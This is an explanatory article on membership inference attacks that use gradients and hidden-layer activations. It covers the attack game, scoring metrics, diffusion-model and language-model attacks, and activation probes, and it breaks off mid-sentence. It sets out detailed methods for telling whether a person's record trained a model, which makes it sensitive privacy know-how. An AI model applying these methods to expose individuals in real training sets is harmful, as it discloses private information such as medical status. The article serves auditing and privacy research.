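# Membership inference from gradients and intermediate layers: how the attacks work and when an attacker can get the training samples they need

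## What membership inference is and what an attacker may have

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the data used to train a machine learning model. The attacker already has the record, say a patient's file, and some access to the trained model. The idea is older than its use on neural networks. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces it to work by Homer and colleagues on genomic data, where an attacker could tell from published statistics whether one person's genome was in the underlying study.

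Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model on the records of 10,000 patients from its kidney clinic. Anyone who learns that a neighbour's file was among them also learns that the neighbour probably has kidney disease. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) gave an example of this kind, still the standard one, in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. What membership reveals depends on how the hospital chose the training set. If it had used all its admissions, membership would reveal only that the neighbour was once a patient there. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) argue in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that in most scenarios membership is not a serious disclosure in itself, and that researchers measure it as a proxy for leakage that could do more harm.

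That proxy role explains why auditors like the test, which is also easy to define and fairly easy to run. A membership attack can work on a model that already exists. Other ways of measuring leakage, such as planting artificial "canary" records in the training data, require changing the training process, as *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) points out. The test also has a legal use. EU data protection law covers only personal data, so a developer may want to claim that a model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, holds in a formal opinion (EDPB, 2024) that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that regulators should judge each claim case by case. Slides from the board's secretariat (EDPB, 2025) list resistance to membership inference among the things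 to check.

### The membership game

Researchers define the attack as a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and an attacker. In the version of Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, it goes like this:

1. The challenger draws n records at random from a population and trains a model on them.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin.
3. On heads, the challenger picks a record at random from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a record from the population.
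4. The attacker receives the record, access to the model, the number n and knowledge of the population, and guesses how the coin fell.

An attacker who guesses without using the model is right half the time. Yeom and colleagues therefore measure the attacker's "advantage", 2 × Pr(correct guess) − 1, which is 0 for such an attacker and close to 1 for one who is almost always right.

In step 3, the challenger deliberately draws the non-member from the whole population, including the training records. If the challenger left those records out, an attacker could gain a small advantage by working out which records were more likely to end up in a training set, and that advantage would not be evidence about the model. However, the challenger occasionally draws a training record, and a guess of "member" then counts as wrong. Carlini and colleagues exclude the training records in their version, but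 the two versions hardly differ when the population is large.

The game also connects the attack to differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any single record can change the outcome of training. A smaller value of the guarantee's parameter, ε, means a stricter limit. Yeom and colleagues proved that the advantage against a model with this guarantee is at most e^ε − 1. This bound is about 0.11 at ε = 0.1, but above ε ≈ 0.69 it exceeds 1 and no longer limits the advantage. NIST notes that large values of ε are common in practice (the 2020 US Census release used 19.61) and recommends empirical audits alongside the theory.

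The meaning of a success rate in this game depends on what stays fixed between rounds. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) separates several cases. If the challenger trains a new model on new data each round, the success rate describes the training method on average. If the model stays fixed and only the tested record changes, it describes that one model, which is what the hospital's auditor wants before a release. If the record stays fixed while the rest of the training set changes, it describes how exposed one patient is. Fixing both the record and the rest of the data gives the version closest to differential privacy.

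### Loss, gradients and layers

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable numbers called weights, and passes the result on. A hidden layer's output for a given input is called its activation. The last layer of a classifier gives one probability per class, so the hospital's model might assign 0.9 to one kidney disease and split the remaining 0.1 among the others.

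The loss measures how wrong that answer is. For classifiers it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A correct diagnosis at 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11; if the true disease got only 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, takes a small random batch B of training records, adds up their gradients, and moves the weights a short step the other way:

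new weights = old weights − η × (sum of the gradients over B)

where η, the learning rate, is a small constant. Training repeats this many thousands of times.

Members and non-members can be told apart because this procedure directly lowers the loss on the training records and only indirectly lowers it on others. The simplest attack, due to Yeom and colleagues, uses only this difference. It computes the loss on a record and classifies the record as a member if the loss is below a threshold. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) applies the same reasoning to the gradient, which training pushes towards zero on each member.

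The attacker still has to choose a threshold for the loss attack, and an easy example will have a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. Most of the extra data that attacks require helps with these problems by showing the attacker what members or non-members normally look like.

### Scoring an attack

Nearly every attack produces a score for each record, with higher scores meaning "more likely a member", and then applies a threshold. Suppose an auditor tries an attack on eight patients whose status the hospital has confirmed. The four members score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The four non-members score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5:

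- The true positive rate (TPR), the share of members that the attack labels as members, is 3 out of 4, or 75%.
- The false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members, is 1 out of 4, or 25%. Some papers call this the false alarm rate.
- Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on members (75%) and on non-members (75%), is 75%. Guessing gives 50%.
- The AUC is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so it does not depend on the threshold. Of the 16 possible pairs the member wins 13, which gives 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5.

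Yeom and colleagues' advantage is the TPR minus the FPR, here 0.5. Moving the threshold up to 0.75 changes the picture: the attack now finds only two of the four members, but it accuses no one falsely. (Eight patients are far too few for a real audit.)

Average accuracy can hide the attacks that matter most. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses on everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Both have the same balanced accuracy, but the first exposes some people with certainty and the second is practically useless. They therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate (TPR) at a very low false positive rate (FPR), such as 0.1%.

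### What the attacker can see

With black-box access, the attacker can send the model inputs and read its outputs, as a customer of an online service does. With white-box access, the attacker has the architecture and weights, and so can compute every activation, the loss, and the gradient for any record whose label is known. Someone who sees only outputs can't compute gradients or activations directly, so nearly all attacks that use them assume white-box access. Such access is more common than it once was. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025) note in *ImpMIA* that many developers now publish their models' weights on sites such as Hugging Face.

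Sources define "white-box" differently. NIST's general definition includes knowledge of the training data, although its passage on membership inference mentions only architecture and parameters. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) counts the full training set as part of white-box access and calls the setting impractical, because an attacker who holds the training set has nothing left to infer. That follows from the definition, but an attacker can have the weights without the data. Someone who downloads the hospital's model, for example, gets no patient files with it. *LeakBoost* (2026) assumes an attacker who has every weight and can run any computation, but has no training records, only other data from the same distribution. From here on, "white-box access" means access to the weights and nothing more.

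Researchers still disagree about how much access to the weights helps an attacker. An influential 2019 proof showed that, under certain conditions, an attacker with only the outputs can do as well as one with the weights. Suri and colleagues show that those conditions do not hold for models trained with SGD, and that the best possible attack does need the weights. Golbari and colleagues report that earlier white-box attacks still had a lower TPR than the best black-box attacks at very low FPR. Both findings can be true, because proving that the best possible attack needs the weights does not provide a practical way to carry it out.

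### Shadow models

White-box attacks set out to extend a black-box method from Shokri and colleagues, who trained a classifier to recognise members from the target model's outputs. They assumed an attacker who knows none of the target's members and so has no labelled examples to learn from. The attacker instead collects data resembling the target's training data and trains several "shadow models" on parts of it, imitating the target as closely as possible. Because the attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, they can run members and non-members through it and label the outputs. They then train an attack model on these labelled outputs and apply it to the target. In a test on Texas hospital stays, Shokri and colleagues used ten shadow models to attack a Google-trained classifier that had learned from 10,000 records. The attack's accuracy was over 70%, against 50% for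 guessing. The shadow data need not be real patient records, and they also tried records built from population statistics, noisy versions of real data, and synthetic records found by querying the target. Extending the method by giving the attack model activations and gradients instead of outputs is awkward, because two networks trained separately need not organise their hidden layers in the same way.

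### The kinds of extra data

Descriptions of attacks often mention that the attacker "needs extra training samples". That phrase can mean at least five things.

| Kind of data | What the attacker holds | Example: the hospital's kidney model |
|---|---|---|
| Known members | Records the attacker knows were in the training set | 500 files that a partner clinic contributed to the training set |
| Known non-members | Records the attacker knows were not in it | Files of patients who first came to the clinic after training ended |
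| Population samples | Records from the same distribution, with no known overlap | Kidney patients' files from a similar hospital nearby |
| Candidate pool | A set containing all or part of the training set, without labels | The clinic's register of 40,000 patients, from which the hospital picked its 10,000 |
| Leave-one-out knowledge | Every training record except the one in question | The other 9,999 files |

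These differ greatly in how hard they are to get. Population samples may require only a comparable public dataset, while it is hard to imagine anyone outside the hospital having leave-one-out knowledge. Papers that seem similar can require very different knowledge. *LeakBoost* needs population samples to approximate how non-members behave. The main attack of Nasr and colleagues needs many known members. In their experiment on CIFAR100, a standard set of labelled images, the attacker knew 25,000 of the target's 50,000 training images, plus 5,000 non-members. For the kidney model, the same proportion of the training data would be 5,000 patient files.

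The difference between population samples and known non-members is smaller. A random person from a large population is almost certainly not in the training set, so population samples can usually be treated as non-members. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (Haghifam, Smith and Ullman, 2025) uses this approximation in its version of the game, where the attacker knows the population only through independent samples from it. The approximation is less accurate when the population is small. If the hospital treats most of the kidney patients in its region, a file drawn from those patients may well be a training record.

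Population samples and a candidate pool are easier to confuse, and confusing them matters more. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) defines a game in which the attacker receives the "population pool" from which the challenger drew the training set. The attacker therefore has every training record, but without membership labels. Nasr and colleagues are similarly ambiguous about what their attack requires when the attacker knows no members. Their summary table describes the data as samples from the same distribution, but their description of the method assumes a dataset that partly overlaps the training set. A file from another hospital would fit only the first description. Golbari and colleagues, who state openly that their own attack requires a pool, say that experiments on earlier black-box attacks also gave the attacker one, although the stated assumptions did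 not mention it.

Leave-one-out knowledge is the extreme case, and it suits an auditor better than an attacker. The hospital's auditor has all 10,000 files and can ask, for each patient, what someone who knew the other 9,999 could infer. Suri and colleagues, whose attack needs this knowledge, present the attack as an auditing tool and explicitly do not claim that it is a better attack for adversaries.

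## Computing gradients with respect to weights and inputs

Computing the gradient of the loss on a labelled record takes two passes through the network. The forward pass gives the prediction and the loss. The backward pass, or backpropagation, applies the chain rule one layer at a time, from the loss back to the first weights. The gradient tends to be smaller for members than for non-members.

### Why training leaves a trace

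Write g(x) for the gradient of the loss on record x with respect to the weights. When SGD takes a small step on a batch B, the loss on x changes by approximately

−η × (sum of g(x) · g(i) over all records i in B)

where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. If x is in the batch, one term of the sum is g(x) · g(x), the squared length of its own gradient. That term is never negative, so it always pushes the loss on x down. A record outside the batch gets only the cross terms. These often help too, because one kidney patient's file resembles another's, but they can also raise the loss. A member collects the extra push every time it comes up in a batch, and a non-member never does. As the loss on a record approaches zero, its gradient normally shrinks as well.

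This argument has a limit, because at a minimum of the training loss the gradients of all the training records add up to zero, but the individual gradients need not be zero. Suppose two patients have identical test results and different diagnoses. The model does best by giving each diagnosis a probability of 50%. The two records' gradients are then equal in size and opposite in direction, and neither shrinks however long training continues. The individual gradients vanish only when the model can fit every record and trains long enough to do so. An image classifier trained for hundreds of passes over a small dataset may come close, but a language model trained only once on most of its text usually does not.

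### The weight gradient of the last layer

For the last layer of a classifier, the gradient has a simple formula. The layer takes the final activation h and computes one score per class, z = Wh + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a list of constants. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Let y be a list with a 1 for the true class c and 0 everywhere else. The loss is then

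L = −log p_c = −z_c + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Differentiating with respect to z_k, the first term gives −y_k and the second gives exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is p_k. So the derivative is p_k − y_k. The weight W_kj affects the loss only by adding W_kj h_j to z_k, and the chain rule gives

∂L/∂W_kj = (p_k − y_k) h_j, or for the whole matrix, ∂L/∂W = (p − y) hᵀ

The squared norm of this matrix is the sum of (p_k − y_k)² h_j² over every k and j. The sum factorises, so

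‖∂L/∂W‖ = ‖p − y‖ × ‖h‖

An auditor can therefore get the last layer's gradient norm from a forward pass alone. Someone who knows the label and sees only the full output probabilities can compute ‖p − y‖. White-box access also provides ‖h‖ and the gradients of all the earlier layers.

### The input gradient

The input gradient describes how the loss would change if the record's features changed slightly while the weights stayed fixed. For a linear classifier, which computes z = Wx + b directly from the features x, each feature x_j affects every score z_k through the weight W_kj. Adding up these effects gives

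∂L/∂x_j = Σ_k W_kj (p_k − y_k), or ∂L/∂x = Wᵀ(p − y)

The input gradient also contains the factor p − y, so it too is small when the prediction is confident and correct. Its norm does not factorise this time, because it depends on the direction of p − y as well as its length. The entries of p − y add up to zero, so a feature with the same weight for every class has an input gradient of zero. In a deeper network, the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the input replaces W. Words cannot be changed slightly, so attacks on language models use the gradient with respect to the input embedding, which is the list of numbers that represents each piece of text inside the model.

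### A worked example

Suppose the kidney model predicts one of three diseases, the true disease is listed first, and the norm of h is 10 for every patient.

| Prediction p | Loss | ‖p − y‖ | Last-layer gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), a member | 0.02 | 0.024 | 0.24 |
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), a non-member | 0.36 | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| (0.70, 0.30, 0) | 0.36 | 0.42 | 4.2 |
| (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) | 0.36 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

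For the member, p − y is (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01). Its norm is the square root of 0.0006, or about 0.024, and multiplying by 10 gives 0.24. The non-member's gradient is about 15 times as large.

The last two rows have the same loss because the loss depends only on the probability of the true disease. Their gradient norms differ because the model puts the remaining 30% on one wrong disease in one case and splits it between two in the other. (Softmax never gives exactly 0, so the 0 stands for a very small number.) Gradients therefore contain information that the loss does not. With only two classes, ‖p − y‖ equals √2 × (1 − p_c), which the loss determines, so only ‖h‖ adds information at the last layer.

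The extra information may not be about membership. A patient record that produces an unusually large activation gets a large gradient, and an easy case gets a small one, whether or not the model trained on them. A threshold on the gradient norm therefore has the same weakness as a threshold on the loss.

An attacker without access to the weights can still get some of the information that the gradient adds to the loss. *Gap-K%* (2026) analyses the gradients of language models, which classify over possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and arrives at a score that uses only output probabilities. The score is the gap between the log probability of the model's most probable token and that of the token that actually follows, smoothed over neighbouring tokens. Suppose the actual token has probability 0.3. If one other token has the remaining 0.7, the gap is 0.85 and ‖p − y‖ is 0.99. If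 two other tokens have 0.35 each, the gap is 0.15 and ‖p − y‖ is 0.86. The loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the probability of the actual token.

### Reducing millions of numbers to a few

A classifier with one input per weight and only a few thousand labelled examples would mostly learn noise, so nearly every attack compresses the gradient first.

The least detailed summary of a gradient is a single norm, usually the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares. Different gradients can have the same L2 norm. For example, (5, 0, 0, 0) and (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) both have an L2 norm of 5. But the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values, is 5 for the first and 10 for the second, and the largest entry is 5 for the first and 2.5 for the second. Using several norms together therefore shows whether a record's gradient is concentrated in a few weights or spread across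 many.

Keeping a separate gradient norm for each layer preserves more information than combining them into one. Golbari and colleagues used per-layer norms to build a baseline that needs no trained classifier. They computed the gradient norm in every layer for an image and its mirror image, ranked the candidates in each layer from smallest norm to largest, and averaged the ranks. Ranking stops a layer with naturally large gradients from dominating the average. They also tried replacing the gradient of the loss with the gradient of the margin, which is the true class's score minus the highest score among the wrong classes.

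An attacker can also compute gradients for only some layers, or multiply the gradient by a random matrix with few rows, which roughly preserves the distances between gradients. Nasr and colleagues compressed gradients less than most, feeding them into a neural network that learned how to summarize them from known members.

### GSA: layer norms against diffusion models

*White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2023; final version in the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium, 2025) contains the most thorough test of per-layer norms on image generators. The paper calls its attack GSA, for "gradient attack based on subsampling and aggregation". Its motivating case is an artist who suspects that a public model was trained on their work without permission and downloads the model to check.

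A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, the developer mixes an image with random noise ε, with more noise at later "timesteps", and the network predicts the noise. The loss at timestep t is the squared distance between the true and predicted noise. A model typically has 1,000 timesteps, so each image has 1,000 losses and 1,000 gradients. Each gradient is twice the prediction error multiplied by the derivatives of the predicted noise with respect to the weights. The derivatives depend on the image, just as h depends on the record in (p − y)hᵀ, so two images with equal losses can have different gradients.

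The attack computes its features as follows:

1. Choose 10 equally spaced timesteps.
2. At each one, add fresh random noise to the image and compute the loss.
3. In the faster version, GSA1, average the ten losses and backpropagate once. In the slower version, GSA2, backpropagate separately for each of the ten losses.
4. Take the squared L2 norm of the gradient in each layer. GSA2 then averages these norms over the ten timesteps.
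5. Feed the resulting list, with one number per layer, to a classifier.

The two versions can give different numbers. GSA1 takes the norm of an average gradient, so gradients from different timesteps can cancel if they point in opposite directions, while GSA2 avoids this by averaging the norms. On Imagen, a text-to-image model with about 250 million weights in this implementation, GSA1 took under two hours and GSA2 took nearly six.

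The attacker could instead search for the timesteps that best separate members from non-members. In a trial on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, this search raised accuracy only from 93.2% to 94.7% and took nine times as long. Choosing timesteps at random intervals gave 80.1% accuracy.

Pang and colleagues trained the classifier on members and non-members of shadow models, so they needed no known members of the target model. They trained six shadow models for the attacks on an unconditional diffusion model (one that generates images without a text prompt) and two for the attack on Imagen. An attacker therefore needs enough population samples and computing power to train several diffusion models. Separately trained networks also organise their hidden layers differently. Layer norms reduce this problem because a layer's norm stays the same if its units are reordered.

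The results were close to perfect. In the table, "loss only" refers to the same attack using the losses at the sampled timesteps as features. The test sets had equal numbers of members and non-members, so accuracy is balanced accuracy.

| Training data | Attack | Accuracy | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Loss only | 82.2% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| | GSA1 | 99.3% | 99.7% | 82.9% |
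| | GSA2 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 58.6% |
| ImageNet | Loss only | 70.2% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| | GSA1 | 99.2% | 99.5% | 93.7% |
| | GSA2 | 98.3% | 96.4% | 74.3% |
| MS COCO (Imagen) | Loss only | 68.4% | 7.3% | 1.1% |
| | GSA1 | 97.7% | 95.4% | 62.7% |
| | GSA2 | 99.4% | 99.8% | 97.6% |

(The paper's running text gives 78.75% for GSA2 on CIFAR-10 at 1% FPR, but both of its results tables give about 98%.)

The comparison with the loss is convincing because only the features changed. The absolute numbers are weaker evidence about public models, because these targets made many passes over small datasets, which made memorisation easier. The unconditional models trained on 8,000 images for 400 passes. Imagen trained on 30,000 images for 600,000 steps in batches of 64, or about 1,280 passes. Shorter training weakened the attack sharply. With shadow models trained for 200,000 steps, GSA2 reached 84.9% accuracy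 against an Imagen model trained for 400,000 steps, but only 60.7% against one trained for 200,000. The attack also works best when the shadow models fit their data about as closely as the target fits its own, but the attacker may not know how long the target trained.

Changes to training that discourage memorising also make the attack less accurate. When the developer randomly mirrored images during training, GSA1's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.3% to 79.3%, and the loss-only attack fell to 52.4%. RandAugment, which applies stronger random distortions, brought all three attacks down to about 51%. DP-SGD, a version of SGD that limits the size of each record's gradient and adds noise, had the same effect. Golbari and colleagues also note that gradient-norm methods fail under strong augmentation, probably because the model rarely sees the original image during training, so training does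 less to shrink the gradient on it. An auditor should therefore find out how the developer augmented the data before treating low attack accuracy as reassuring.

An attacker can skip some of the computation, because gradients from the top 80% of layers were enough for the best results, and 30% was enough for the ImageNet model.

### A likelihood-ratio test on batch gradients

GSA attacks the finished model. An attacker who watches training can test more directly whether a record's gradient was part of the average that produced the last update. In *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy*, Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci (2023) derived the best possible test for a single step of ordinary SGD, assuming large batches. They call it GLiR, for gradient likelihood ratio.

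Let m be the average of the n gradients in a batch, and g the gradient of the record in question. Across the population, gradients have mean μ and covariance Σ, a matrix that describes how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. By the central limit theorem, m roughly follows a normal distribution in both cases:

- If the record was not in the batch, m has mean μ and covariance Σ/n.
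- If it was, m has mean μ + (g − μ)/n and covariance Σ(n − 1)/n².

Including a record in the batch moves the average gradient slightly towards that record's own gradient. With a batch of 100, a record whose gradient is one standard deviation from the mean in a given entry moves the average there by a hundredth of a standard deviation, while the average itself varies by a tenth. The evidence accumulates across entries, so with 10,000 uncorrelated entries the total shift is about 10 times the spread of the average, and the test almost never fails. In general, the separation grows like √(d/n), where d is the number of weights and n is the batch size, so membership is easier to detect with larger models and smaller batches.

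For each step that the attacker observes, the test goes like this:

1. Compute gradients on population samples, using the model's weights at that step, and estimate μ and Σ from them.
2. Compute g for the record in question with the same weights.
3. Measure how far g is from the batch average, S = (n − 1)(m − g)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (m − g). Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to differences in entries that vary a lot anyway.
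4. Measure how unusual the record is, K = (g − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (g − μ).
5. Find the probability of a value as small as S if the record had not been in the batch. The relevant distribution is a non-central chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom and non-centrality nK, which standard statistics software provides.

The attacker adds up the logarithms of these probabilities over the steps and guesses "member" if the total is below a threshold. Step 4 matters because an atypical gradient shifts the average more, so unusual patients are more exposed.

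The attacker needs the batch size, population samples, and the weights and average gradient at every step they test, but no known members or shadow models. Someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have the weights and gradients from each step. An attacker could have them in federated learning, where several parties train a model together by exchanging gradients instead of data. If the hospital trained its kidney model this way with other clinics, a participant who received the averaged gradients could run the test.

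The covariance matrix is the practical obstacle, because it has d² entries and the attacker can't invert a plain estimate of it without more than d population samples. For the diffusion model that Pang and colleagues attacked on CIFAR-10, which has about 114 million weights, the matrix would have over 10¹⁶ entries. Leemann and colleagues tested much smaller cases. On CIFAR-10, they fine-tuned only a last layer with 650 weights, using a single batch of 500 images. Their formula gives a separation of 1.14 for this setup, which corresponds to a TPR of about 12% at 1% FPR.

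The attack matched the theory on simulated gradients whose mean and covariance were known, but was weaker on real gradients, where these values had to be estimated. In theory, observing five steps should have raised the separation to about 2.5, but it added little on CIFAR-10 and almost nothing on two tabular datasets. The theory treats the steps as independent, whereas real updates are so small that successive averages are nearly the same. Even so, the attack identified members in models trained for only five steps, on which a loss-based likelihood-ratio attack failed completely.

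### Gradient attacks on language models

Language models are harder targets, because they have billions of weights and usually see each text only a few times. *Pandora's White-Box* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attacked Pythia, a family of models whose developers published both the training data and a held-out set. The attack computed the L1 norm, the L2 norm and the largest entry of the gradient for every layer and for the input embedding. This reduced the gradient of the largest model, which has 6.9 billion weights, to 1,170 features. Classifiers were then trained on these features from 10,000 known members and 10,000 non-members. The AUC was above 0.7, and on the model with one billion weights the attack found 22% of members at an FPR of 0.5%, compared with 0.25% for thresholding the loss. Training the classifiers on about 1,000 samples already gave good results.

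A second version of the attack computes the last-layer gradient without white-box access. Earlier work had found that an attacker can recover a language model's last weight matrix through its public interface, up to an unknown linear transformation. With that matrix and the model's output scores, Wang and colleagues computed p − y, recovered a transformed version of h, and multiplied the two to get the gradient. The unknown transformation is the same for every text, so a classifier can learn to compensate for it. The attack reached an AUC of at most 0.69, was much weaker than the white-box version at low FPR, and still needed the labelled samples.

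Two attacks from 2026 have far higher reported scores, and in both cases the choice of non-members probably explains part of the gain. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, GDS. It attaches small extra matrices to the model using the fine-tuning method LoRA and computes their gradients without changing any weights. LoRA adds a product BA to a weight matrix W, with A random and B zero at the start. If G is the gradient for W, then the gradient for B is, up to a constant, GAᵀ, a random projection of G down to 16 dimensions per output unit.

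GDS then computes eight statistics for each of these matrices. Two describe the size of the entries, two their spread, two how strongly the gradient concentrates in a few entries, and two where in the matrix the largest entries lie. A small neural network learns to classify texts as members or non-members from these statistics, using 30% of the benchmark and its membership labels. Processing one text takes about a second on a model with 7 billion weights, compared with 0.07 seconds for a loss-based score.

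On WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia texts, GDS reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.96 across five models. But WikiMIA separates members from non-members by date, with all non-members from 2023. When Zhang and colleagues deleted every year from the texts, the AUC on LLaMA-7B fell from 0.96 to 0.84. On the Wikipedia part of MIMIR, a benchmark whose members and non-members are much more alike, GDS reached only 0.63 to 0.65 on the same five models, no better than a simple score based on output probabilities. GDS did better on other parts of MIMIR, such as computer code (0.88 to 0.92), where simple scores also did fairly well.

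The classifiers also transferred poorly between datasets. One trained on scientific papers scored 0.66 on WikiMIA, and one trained on WikiMIA scored 0.68 on the papers. The most useful of the eight statistics was the position of the largest entries among a layer's output units. The order of units in a hidden layer is largely arbitrary, so it is hard to see why this position should indicate membership in general. It could easily indicate topic or period, if texts on the same subject activate the same units. An attacker using GDS should therefore assume they need labelled samples from the same source as the texts they want to test.

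The second attack, *G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026), takes one step of gradient ascent, changing the weights slightly to raise the loss on a question and its answer. It measures the loss, the score of the correct token and the last hidden state's component along a random direction, each before and after the step, and how far the hidden state moved. A logistic regression, trained on 70% of a labelled set of 500 members and 500 non-members, turns these seven numbers into a membership score. The AUC ranged from 0.90 to above 0.999 across three models and three datasets.

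Ranjan and colleagues fine-tuned the target models on the members to produce strong memorisation. The non-members were questions about events after the model's original training, or questions with plausible but wrong answers. A language model should give a wrong answer a lower probability even without fine-tuning on the right one, so the classifier may partly detect false statements. Testing the same questions on the models before fine-tuning would show how large this effect is.

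The individual features also cast doubt on the gradient explanation. For a small enough step, the rise in loss is η times the squared gradient norm, so if the explanation were right, members should show a clearly smaller rise. In the test on Llama, the average rise, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.302 for members and 0.300 for non-members. Removing all measurements taken after the step lowered the AUC only from 0.960 to 0.950. The clearest difference was in the hidden state. Its component along the random direction changed by an average of 0.33 for members and 0.51 for non-members, also on a scale from 0 to 1.

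## Reading the activations of intermediate layers

An attacker needs only a forward pass to read activations. They feed a record to the model, copy the output of one or more hidden layers, and look for patterns that differ between members and non-members. Unlike the loss and its gradient, a classifier's activations don't depend on the record's label, so someone who knew a neighbour's test results but not the diagnosis could still try the attack on a hospital's diagnostic model.

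In a language model, every layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. Pythia-1B has 16 layers and 2,048 numbers per hidden state, so a text of 100 tokens gives more than three million activations. Attackers shrink these much as they shrink gradients, by averaging the hidden states over the tokens, keeping only the last token's hidden states, or computing summary statistics for each layer.

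### What activations can add to the output

An attacker who has one layer's activations and the weights of the later layers can run the rest of the model to get the output. An ideal attacker with this access therefore does at least as well as an ideal attacker who has only the output.

Attackers who use hidden activations usually train a classifier on records of known status, because nobody knows in advance how a particular hidden unit responds to members. The loss attack needs no such training, since members are already known to have lower losses on average. Suppose the kidney model's last hidden layer has 2,000 units and the attacker knows which of 1,000 patients were in the training data. A linear classifier, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin. Perfect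 accuracy on these patients is therefore no evidence that the attack works. The classifier has to be tested on other patients of known status, and its accuracy on them could well be lower than that of a simple loss threshold.

*LeakBoost* reports experiments in which activations helped little in an earlier attack called IA, for "input activations". IA trains a classifier on shadow models. Its features are the activations of the last hidden layer, the gradient of the loss with respect to them, and each unit's contribution to the true class's score. With five shadow models, IA's AUC ranged from 0.495 to 0.62 across four image classifiers and two datasets. GLiR, the likelihood-ratio test on weight gradients, scored higher in all eight cases. One likely reason for IA's low scores is that the same unit has a different role in each separately trained network.

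### Why late layers usually reveal more

Training affects a member's activations most directly near the output. The gradient of the loss with respect to the last activation h is Wᵀ(p − y), the same formula as for the input gradient of a linear classifier. Each time a member appears in a batch, SGD adjusts the earlier layers so that h moves in the opposite direction, which raises the true class's score relative to the others. The first layers of an image model mostly detect edges and textures that thousands of records share, so any single record has little influence on those layers.

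An ideal attacker who knows the weights would learn at least as much from the first layer's activations as from the last layer's, because each layer's activations determine the next layer's. Experiments that find more leakage in late layers must therefore be measuring how easily a classifier can find the signal there from limited examples. An auditor who finds little leakage in an early layer hasn't shown that its activations are safe to share.

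Huang, Huang and Meng (2024), in *Intermediate Outputs Are More Sensitive Than You Think*, looked for a way to rank layers by risk without running an attack. They tracked two quantities for each layer of several image classifiers during training:

- The degrees of freedom are the number of independent directions in which the activations vary across a batch. Huang and colleagues computed the variance along each direction and counted how many of the largest variances add up to 95% of the total.
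- The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the layer's activations with respect to the input. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which a small change to the input changes the activations. To estimate it, they differentiated random combinations of the activations and counted directions in the same way.

Both quantities fell early in training and then rose again. Huang and colleagues interpret the fall as the network compressing its inputs into general features, and the rise as the network retaining more detail about individual inputs. They compared the rise, from the lowest point to the end of training, with the accuracy of a membership attack on that layer alone. The attack followed the method of Nasr and colleagues, who had also found late layers more revealing. This method needs known members to train its classifier.

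| Network and data | Layer | Rise in degrees of freedom | Rise in Jacobian rank | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 1 | 267% | 0.1% | 54.8% |
| | 2 | 525% | 22% | 68.1% |
| | 3 | 625% | 91% | 69.4% |
| | 4 | 2,900% | 350% | 71.1% |
| | 5 | 2,800% | 1,511% | 72.9% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 1 | 271% | 2.6% | 71.3% |
| | 2 | 467% | 148% | 73.1% |
| | 3 | 867% | 667% | 75.2% |
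| One-layer network, MNIST | 1 | 27% | 0.8% | 78.3% |

Within each network, the attack does better on layers where the rank rose more. But the rise in rank and the attack accuracy both increase with depth, so the results can't show whether rank matters or depth alone explains the pattern. The relationship also breaks down between networks. The one-layer network, trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, has almost no rise in rank and the highest attack accuracy. (Huang and colleagues don't give the proportion of members in their test sets, so it's unclear how far 78% is above guessing.)

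Neither quantity measures a difference between members and non-members. The paper is also inconsistent, because its introduction associates higher risk with few degrees of freedom, while its results associate it with a rise in them. A developer could compute both quantities from ordinary training batches and use them to choose which layers to attack first, but would still need to run the attack.

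### Classifiers on hidden states

The most direct way to attack a language model's hidden states is to train a small classifier, or "probe", on each layer. Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2024), in *LUMIA*, did this in three steps:

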